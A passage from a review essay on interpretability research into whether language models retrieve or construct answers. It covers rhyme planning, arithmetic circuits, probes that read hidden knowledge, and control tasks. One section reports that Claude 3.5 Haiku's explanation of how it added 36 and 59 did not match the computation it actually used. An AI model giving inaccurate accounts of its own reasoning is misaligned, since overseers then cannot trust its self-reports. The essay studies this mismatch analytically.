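Later researchers have reproduced parts of this result. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that activating the features for a different rhyme changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights. But the words before the new rhyme did little to lead up to it. When the researchers gave a model those words without activating the features, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. That figure is somewhat inflated because they tested only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully. Still, it suggests that these models choose an ending early but, unlike Claude,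 do not write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

Studies agree less about where the planning happens. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes could predict the rhyme much better from the line break than from the words after it, but within the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model clearly showed this advantage. *What's the plan?* (2026), which used different measures, found signs of planning even in small models, and stronger signs in models trained to follow instructions.

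*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that changing features at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any of the open models tested, which are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. These tests used far fewer features than Lindsey and colleagues did, so they may have left out the relevant ones. The two sets of results are compatible if small models plan a little, somewhere other than the line break, and only larger models store a plan at the line break.

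### Adding 36 and 59

A model could memorise the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so correct answers alone don't show how it adds them. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel routes. One estimated the total at about 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

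Lookup-table features, as the researchers call them, do the central step in each route. One is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Like many people, the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, and it uses them to construct sums of larger numbers. It can also use a sum without stating it. When it completed a line of code that multiplied 4 + 5 by 3, it treated 9 as an intermediate result and answered 27.

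The feature for 6 and 9 was active in unexpected places. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model use a measurement's start time and the usual duration to predict when the measurement would end. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the publication year, 1995. The model could get this by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

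The intervention shows that the model worked out at least the last digit of 1995, even though many reference lists give that year for volume 36 of *Polymer*. Searching the training text would therefore have given the wrong impression that the model recalled the whole year from memory.

### Is there a direction for reasoning?

Tracing one answer at a time is slow. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a general signal that would distinguish reasoning from recall. They studied four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each layer $l$, they recorded the hidden state $h^{(l)}$ at the last token of each question, just before the model began to answer, and subtracted one average from another:

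$$r^{(l)} = \text{mean of } h^{(l)} \text{ over reasoning questions} - \text{mean of } h^{(l)} \text{ over memory questions}$$

The result is a direction in the space of possible hidden states. Reasoning questions mostly fell towards one end and memory questions towards the other, in English and Chinese and across many subjects. Hong and colleagues also shifted the hidden states along this direction while the models were answering, towards the reasoning end for reasoning questions and the memory end for memory questions. After they tuned the size of the shift on separate questions, the models did better on both reasoning and memory questions.

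Some questions fell in between. GPT-4o had rated one set of questions from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning, and these ratings closely matched the questions' positions along the direction, with rank correlations of 0.84 in Llama 3 and 0.75 in Mistral. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, were near the middle. These results fit a continuum but don't establish one, because a hidden state in the middle could come from a process halfway between recall and reasoning or from some of each side by side.

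Another problem is that the labels describe the questions rather than how the models answered them. Hong and colleagues would have counted a school mathematics problem as reasoning even if a model had memorised the solution. The direction might therefore reflect what a question looks like rather than how the model answers it.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) provides some evidence for this worry. It compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions of similar length, using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. A single direction in the model's hidden states separated the two sets perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. (AUC is the chance that the method scores a random mathematics problem above a random factual question, so 0.5 is guessing.) But a classifier based only on which words each question contained reached 0.99.

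Nabi mainly wanted to find out whether the direction survives further training. A public version of the same model had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In that version a single direction still separated the two groups perfectly, but the direction had changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged 0.45 over the layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network.

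Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so part of the original direction remained. Nabi didn't intervene on either direction, and studied only one small model before and after training. The result is still evidence against treating Hong and colleagues' direction as a fixed switch between two modes. Their success in changing the models' performance shows that the direction affects what those models do, but not that one end of it produces retrieved answers and the other constructed ones.

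### Asking the model how it got 95

A model's description of how it reached an answer can be wrong, although asking for one is easier than tracing the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The traced computation combined the 6 and the 9, but it used an estimate of the total instead of carrying the 1.

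The researchers think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned the explanation from texts in which people describe the schoolbook method. It developed its own methods of adding because they helped it predict the right numbers, and nothing in training required these methods to match the explanation. The model's explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59 that isn't the way the model added them.

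Changing a model's hidden state can also make it report one fact while reasoning from another. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B had to follow a rule that assigned blue and green to Anna, and red and brown to Ben. When the researchers changed one part of the hidden state, the model reported a different colour but still chose the same person. Changing another part altered the choice of person but not the reported colour. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the choice of person about half the time. Because these interventions were artificial, they don't show that a model's reports and reasoning disagree in ordinary use, but they do show that a report is imperfect evidence of the fact the model is using.

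*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined several other experiments that had seemed to show that models can observe their own hidden states. In one, a model sees sentences labelled according to where its own hidden states fall along some direction, and has to predict the label of a new sentence. Llama 3.1 models did this well, but a simple classifier given only the sentences' initial embeddings, before the network had processed them, usually did as well or better. The models could therefore have succeeded by noticing what sentences with the same label had in common. When Singh and colleagues used a direction based on shuffled labels, which no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than if they had always given the most common label.

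Another of these experiments is more directly about retrieval. A prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The model must then predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its own hidden states favour the memorised answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers given only the initial embeddings of "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 57%. The comparison is uneven because the classifiers could learn from hundreds of examples and the models from only 30. Even so, the models barely beat the 42% they would have scored by always choosing the most common level.

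Singh and colleagues also tested whether models notice when someone adds a concept to their hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B often did. But it also reported interference with its hidden states when the researchers had only told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. When they asked it whether the text, its hidden states or neither had been altered, it performed close to chance. It seems to have detected something unusual without being able to tell where the change was.

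These results don't prove that models lack access to their internal states. The shuffled labels, for instance, may have been too hard to learn from a few examples. The results of *Looking Inward* suggest some access, but Singh and colleagues point out that a model might predict its own behaviour by repeating the computation instead of observing it, as someone might predict their answer to a sum by doing the sum. For now, a model's claim that it remembered an answer or worked it out is weak evidence of how it produced the answer unless something else supports the claim.

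### When memory gives way to a method

The clearest contrast between retrieval and construction comes from a very small network. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 55 and 71, which add up to 126, the answer is 13. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

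The researchers traced the method it had learned. The network treats each number $a$ as an angle on a circle with 113 steps, $\theta_a = 2\pi a/113$, and adds two angles with standard formulas from trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Moving 55 steps around the circle and then 71 more ends at 13, so the network gets the remainder without dividing. Neighbouring answers such as 12 and 14 score almost as well on a single circle. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

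At various points in training, the researchers disabled this method to see how well the network did from memory, and then disabled everything else to see how well the method worked alone. The method developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Those answers disappeared later because training penalised large weights, and storing them took more weights than the method did. So the network could retrieve the answer to a sum early in training and construct the same answer later, and for a time it could do both. This is good evidence that retrieving and constructing an answer differ in kind, although it comes from a tiny network with a single task, and the change happened only when training favoured simple solutions.

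The answers that researchers have traced in large models seem to mix two kinds of process. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" by two lookups in sequence and by a shortcut at the same time, and it needed a memorised table of digits to reach 95. One process follows a stored link from a cue to a result, while the other passes one result on to the next link, and a swap can reveal the difference. Most constructed answers need both, in proportions that vary from question to question, and this variation may fully explain the apparent continuum in Hong and colleagues' results.

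*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) predicts that disrupting the parts of a network responsible for recall should damage factual retrieval but leave reasoning intact, and that disrupting the parts responsible for reasoning should do the opposite. This prediction could be used to test whether recall and reasoning are separate processes. If most answers combine the two, the result will depend on where the facts come from. A model that can't recall that Dallas is in Texas will also fail to construct "Austin", however good its reasoning is. The damage should be much smaller when the prompt supplies the facts, as with the tables Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5.

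## Evidence from reading unstated answers in a model's internal states

Tracing starts with an answer a model gave and works back to the computation behind it. To find answers a model doesn't give, researchers usually show it a question with a possible answer and train a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If the probe does better than the model's own output, they often conclude that the model knows more than it says.

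### "Are cats mammals?"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read a model's knowledge without telling the probe which answers were right. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". They then trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising

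$$\left(p^+ - (1-p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term pushes one of them towards zero, so that the probe can't output 0.5 every time. A probe that tracks truth has to satisfy both conditions, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a hidden state to satisfy them.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were right 71.2% of the time and the models' own answers 67.2%. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues started the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's stayed above 80%. The model still seems to have had the right answers while imitating the wrong ones. However, the models behaved much the same when the questions at the start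 had correct answers, so the unusual prompt, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used answers already marked right or wrong to train probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. The probes worked best at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, a probe at those tokens had an AUC of 0.85, while the best score based on output probabilities had 0.75.

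They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model usually answered wrongly or was split between a right answer and a wrong one. Some improvement was almost guaranteed on questions the model usually got wrong, because its most common answer to them was wrong by definition. But the probe still had to identify a correct answer that the model seldom gave.

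Burns and colleagues reported that their probe worked across unrelated tasks, and suggested that models may represent truth in a general way. Orgad and colleagues found much less transfer. When they trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, it usually beat chance but rarely beat predictions based on the model's output probabilities. It did better when both tasks needed a similar skill, such as recalling facts.

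*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise reports that probes for different tasks mostly rely on nearly perpendicular directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes for some kinds of truth transferred well, but a probe trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. A probe's success on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that it detects what the model treats as true in general.

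### Ranking the answers to one question

A probe that detects errors may be picking up only the model's uncertainty, just as a student can be sure she got a question wrong without knowing the right answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by defining knowledge as the ability to rank different answers to the same question.

Their definition starts with a question $q$, a set of correct wordings of the answer and a set of plausible wrong answers. A scoring method $S$ gives each answer a number. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, the model's knowledge of the question according to $S$ is the share of pairs that $S$ ranks the right way:

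$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?", the correct answers are "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and the wrong ones are "Lyon", "London" and "Marseille". Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. If a method ranks the answers in the order Paris, Lyon, the city of Paris, London, Marseille, it gets every pair right except "the city of Paris" and "Lyon", so $K_q$ is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge perfect only when every pair is in the right order.

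An external scoring method uses only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, while an internal method can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a margin too large to be noise.

#### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Each question has a single right answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another model grade them. If the correct answer wasn't among the samples, which happened for 64% of the questions, they added it from a database.

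They compared three external methods. Two used the probability that the model would write the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. In the third, they showed the model the answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability that it would say so.

For the internal method, the researchers trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, because otherwise the probe might have learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. They also kept the people and products in the training questions out of the test, so that the probe couldn't learn the test answers during training. As a check, they trained classifiers on the words alone, or on the initial embeddings, to label test answers as right or wrong. These classifiers scored about 50%, which is chance, while a probe on the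 hidden states scored 64%.

The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external method. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%. Size does not easily explain the differences between models, since Llama and Gemma are about equally large.

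Llama's gap was small mainly because it was good at judging answers it was shown. It could often recognise an answer it was unlikely to produce, as models did in the multiple-choice questions of WikiProfile. A suitable question brings out this kind of knowledge, so the knowledge isn't confined to the hidden states.

The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the study tried only three. None of the three was trained, while the probe learned from thousands of marked answers. A better way of reading the output could therefore shrink the gap. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores.

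#### Who makes the Volvo B58?

The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. When Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, it usually answered "BMW". The table shows the scores of six possible answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
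| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By this measure, Gemma has perfect internal knowledge of who makes the bus. Yet the probe gave even "Volvo Buses" a less than even chance of being correct, and it scored "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group". If we used the probe to mark each answer right or wrong, all six would be marked wrong. Someone who thought Volvo was an unlikely maker, but slightly likelier than BMW, wouldn't normally count as knowing that Volvo made the bus. The definition measures whether the model has information that favours the right answer. On the traditional analysis, knowledge also requires belief, which a model can lack even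 when it ranks the answers well.

### Never in a thousand tries

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those without a correct sample, the probe still ranked the true answer above every wrong one. Luck can't explain much of this, because the probe had to rank the true answer above many different wrong ones, averaging more than 200 for each question about a marriage. Counting only cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1% reduces the share to 7.2% of the questions.

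These answers are unstated in the sense that the model didn't give them in 1,000 attempts. A model that gave a correct answer 0.3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of missing it in every attempt, so the true rate is probably lower than that. The model might still state the answer under a different prompt. Gekhman and colleagues used one prompt for each model, which asked for only the name and so left no room for thinking. Some of the 9% may therefore be ordinary failures of recall that thinking or a cue would fix.

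It is also unclear what the probe detected in these cases. The true answer came from a database of real people and companies, whereas some of the model's wrong answers were probably invented names. A probe that ranked real people above invented ones would often rank the true husband or wife highly, even if the model had stored nothing about the marriage. Researchers could test this by adding the correct answers to other questions as wrong candidates.

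If the probe's ranking reflects the marriage, the model must have stored something about it, because there is almost no way to work out whom a stranger married. Someone who identifies belief with storage would count this as the best kind of evidence that a model believes something it doesn't say. A dispositionalist would want to know whether the stored information affects anything else the model does. The study didn't test this, because the researchers only read the hidden states and didn't change them.

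The probe was also far from reliable. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they took the most probable token at each step, and using the probe to choose among sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Even when the researchers made sure that the true answer was among the candidates, the probe chose correctly for only 32.0% of the questions.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining may have caused some of the failures. This training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer, or reward fluent answers over accurate ones. An answer that was once fairly likely could then become almost impossible to sample, even though the model still had information supporting that answer.

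### Mortgage arrears in US counties

A probe can also estimate a quantity. In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) used hidden states to estimate statistics about regions and companies. They gave Llama 3 8B the beginning of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the true figure from that hidden state. The regression multiplies each of the state's 4,096 numbers by its own weight and adds the results.

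They tested the regression only on counties in states that weren't in its training data. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimates and the true figures. It is 1 if the estimates put the counties or companies in exactly the right order, and about 0 if the estimated order is unrelated to the true one.

| Statistic | Regression on hidden states | Model's written answer |
|---|---|---|
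| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Company's total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Company's ratio of costs to revenue | 0.61 | −0.03 |

For common statistics, the model's written answers were as good as the regression's. The model gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For less common statistics, its answers clustered on a few values, while the regression ranked the counties much more accurately. Fifty known figures were enough for the regression to outperform the written answers on nearly all the statistics.

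Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version trained to think. QwQ used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer instead of 8. It did much better on the three county statistics on which Qwen 2.5 did worst, but it was not consistently better overall. A regression on Qwen 2.5's hidden states was still more accurate than both models' written answers on most statistics, so thinking did not close the gap. QwQ's reasoning about mortgage arrears in Atlantic County, New Jersey, is plainly an attempt to construct an answer. It starts from an assumed national rate and considers whether the county was still recovering from Hurricane Sandy.

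### Did the model store the statistic?

The regression may have read a figure that the model had stored. Alternatively, the hidden state may contain only general information about the county, such as whether it is rural, poor or close to a big city. The regression could learn from the known figures that poorer counties tend to have more overdue mortgages, and use this to estimate the rest. It would then have constructed the statistic itself from the model's general information about the counties.

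Several of the results favour construction by the regression:

- Its estimates put counties in roughly the right order but didn't reproduce exact figures, whereas the written answers often did for population.
- For companies, a prompt with only the name worked as well on most statistics as a prompt that asked for the statistic. The model can hardly have looked up a company's return on equity if nobody mentioned it.
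- A network trained on the hidden states for some statistics usually did worse than the written answers when the researchers used it to estimate another. If the model looked up each figure and stored it in a common format, what the network learned from one statistic should have carried over better.

For counties and other regions, however, naming the statistic in the prompt did improve the estimates, so the model must bring some relevant information together when it reads the question. Buckmann and colleagues also trained a network to estimate a statistic without any true figures for it, using the model's own written answers and true figures for other statistics. The network's estimates were better than the written answers by 7.2 percentage points on average, so the information can't have come entirely from true figures for that statistic. But this isn't retrieval of a stored statistic either,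 because if a model's rough guesses are somewhat higher for poor counties, a network can learn that pattern and smooth out the errors in individual guesses.

Predicting some of the information may not even require a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which three language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than Word2Vec, a much simpler method that represents words based on the words that appear near them. Similarly, the associations of place and company names in the Bank of England study could be enough to predict a good deal about those places and companies.

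A fairly direct test would be to estimate a statistic for a year after the model's training ended, because the model couldn't have stored those figures. If the regression did about as well as it does for 2019, it would probably be constructing the 2019 estimates too. For now, the study is good evidence that hidden states contain useful economic information, but much weaker evidence that Llama 3 knows a county's rate of mortgage arrears and doesn't state it.

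### Is 5.7 × 10² larger than 580?

The study of hidden knowledge tested facts that a model would have to retrieve. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) instead asked which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation and the other isn't, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. A model would nearly always have to construct the answer, because few of these pairs can have appeared in training text.

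They trained one set of probes to estimate a number's size from the hidden state at its last token. In Mistral-7B, the typical error was about 2.3% for numbers in simple test questions and 19% for numbers in scientific papers. They trained another set to predict which of two numbers was larger from the hidden state at the end of the question, just before the model answered. The table compares these probes with the models' written answers, before and after fine-tuning on the same kind of question.

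| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Average of all seven models | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% |

The models made no errors when comparing two numbers in the same notation, so they could apply the word "larger". With mixed notation, Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number. Their prompt contained one worked example, and when the researchers swapped the two numbers in it, Llama-2 switched to always choosing the first, so it was following the order of the example instead of comparing the numbers. With five examples, the models did better, but those with 7 or 8 billion weights were still close to guessing when the two numbers were nearly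 equal.

A linear probe could also make the comparison itself. If the hidden state contains the sizes of both numbers, the probe only has to subtract one from the other, and the model may never have compared them. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this for four of the seven models. Comparing the two estimated sizes worked poorly when one number was less than twice the other, and no better than chance when they were within about 15% of each other. In those four models, the probe trained to pick the larger number remained much more accurate for such close pairs, so the models had probably made the comparison themselves. In the other three, the probe may have made part of the comparison.

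The probes also had an advantage over the written answers, because they learned from 8,000 labeled examples while the models saw only one. After the models were fine-tuned on the same examples, their average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, close to the probes' 96.4%. Fine-tuning may have improved the models' internal comparison as well as their ability to report its result. Still, much of the original gap seems to come from the models not having learned to use that result in this kind of answer.

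Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, this time also rewarding hidden states from which a probe could read the correct comparison. Average accuracy rose further, to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1's fell slightly. Making the comparison easier to read from the hidden states therefore seems to help a model answer correctly. But the researchers didn't alter the hidden states while a model was answering, so they don't know whether the original models used the comparison.

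## Checks on whether an internal reading shows knowledge

A probe that picks out correct answers from a model's hidden states doesn't necessarily show that the model knows them. Researchers train most probes on examples marked right or wrong, so a probe can learn to work out the answer itself from simpler information, as the regression that Buckmann and colleagues fitted to US counties probably did. Even if the answer is present in the hidden states, the model may never use it. To test whether the probe worked out the answer itself, researchers compare it with a method that has no access to the model's knowledge. To test whether the model uses the information, they usually alter the hidden state and check whether the model's behavior changes.

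### Training a probe on random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

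$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. The gap between the scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents them, because the probe learned random labels almost as well. This is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes.

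*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. A probe can usually easily identify the word the model is processing from the hidden state, and it needs little else to learn that word's random label.

Control tasks also have to test for the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. As a control, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

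High selectivity shows that a probe hasn't merely memorised its labels, but the probe, rather than the model, may still have worked out the answer. A probe that subtracts one number from another would also do well on real comparisons and badly on randomly labelled ones.

### Information that depends on the observer

In the standard theory of information, a hidden state can't contain anything about the answer that the question doesn't, because the network computed the state from the question. An observer with unlimited computing power and knowledge would gain nothing by looking inside the model. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, instead measure what a limited observer can use:

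$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of predictors available to the observer, such as all linear probes, $Y$ is the correct verdict and $h$ is the hidden state. The surprise of a prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct verdict. The first $H$ is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve without the hidden state, and the second is the lowest with it. If half the verdicts are "true", the surprise without the hidden state is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.15 bits, so the hidden state contains about 0.85 bits of usable information.

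Unlike information in the standard sense, usable information can increase as a network computes. The product of two large primes determines its factors, but a linear probe could hardly extract them from the product. If a network found the factors and represented them plainly in a later layer, a linear probe could read them there. This gives a clear meaning to the idea that a model constructs an answer from information it already has.

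The amount of information we find in a hidden state depends on the observer we choose. The rest of the network may not use the state the way a linear probe does.

### The model that always answered YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Gnaneswar Villuri and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-0.6B could tell when a conclusion followed from a set of premises. They used 600 arguments, made from 30 logical structures and 20 topics. Each argument appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with a conclusion that a single edit had made invalid. One edit swapped the application that had built successfully with the module that had passed its tests.

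The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so exactly half its answers were right. Yet a linear probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96. The researchers always tested the probe on a logical structure they had left out of its training.

They then examined the model's logit margin, the difference between its raw scores for the two possible answers:

$$m = u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}$$

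The model answers YES whenever the margin $m$ is above zero, and it was above zero for every conclusion. But the margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by margin gave an AUC of 0.89 without any probe. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.4, the model answers YES to both, but a threshold between the two margins would separate them.

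Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They got the same accuracy by using the median margin as the threshold, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Most of the information the probe recovered was therefore also available from the model's output scores.

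Showing the model four worked examples had much the same effect. Accuracy rose to about 81%, and the average margin moved from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, but the order of the margins changed much less. The examples seem to have mainly corrected the model's tendency to answer YES, with little effect on its logic. Thinking raised accuracy further, to 90%, perhaps because it let the model work out verdicts it couldn't reach in a single forward pass.

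The researchers repeated the test with larger models from the same family:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing only between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

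In the larger models, the probe had almost no advantage over the margin. The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO.

The wording of the prompt could also shift the margins. The researchers tried 18 versions of the prompt on each of five models. Across these 90 combinations, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). Each model's ability to rank the conclusions changed much less.

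### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three possible reasons:

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What would recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks the answers well | Ranks them well | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Close to chance | Ranks them well | Access to the hidden states |
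| Absent | Close to chance | Close to chance | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part, since the probe still did better than the margin. "Concealed" means that the step from hidden state to output misses the information, not that the model hides it on purpose. The remaining diagnosis, "absent", is too strong a term, because a more flexible probe might find something, and a model might still reach the answer by thinking.

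The diagnoses don't cover every failure. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with the letters A and B instead of YES and NO, the AUC of its margin fell to 0.03 in one version of the prompt. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, which moving the threshold can't correct. The model had apparently mixed up which letter meant what.

#### An ant on a grid

A probe might recognise an invalid conclusion because it sounds odd, even if the model never compared it with the premises. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82. For conclusions that used the same words but swapped the roles of two things, the AUC was only 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. The model had therefore done some of the logic, but less than the overall AUC of 0.96 suggests.

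A maze task removes any clue to the answer from the statement itself. An ant starts in the middle of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to judge whether a statement of the ant's final position is true. Every false position was the true end of another path, so a probe given the statement without the instructions scored exactly 0.50.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so there was little evidence that the model knew the answers. This result is a useful check on the method because a probe that computed the answers itself might have succeeded even where the model failed.

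On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the margin lacked more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. In this test, which had the fewest misleading clues, the model had worked out little, and most of that was hidden. A new threshold would have recovered only a small part of what it had worked out.

#### Judging an answer by its appearance

Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most earlier studies tested probes. They compared the probes with a simple classifier that used ten visible features of each answer, such as its length, format and whether it looked complete.

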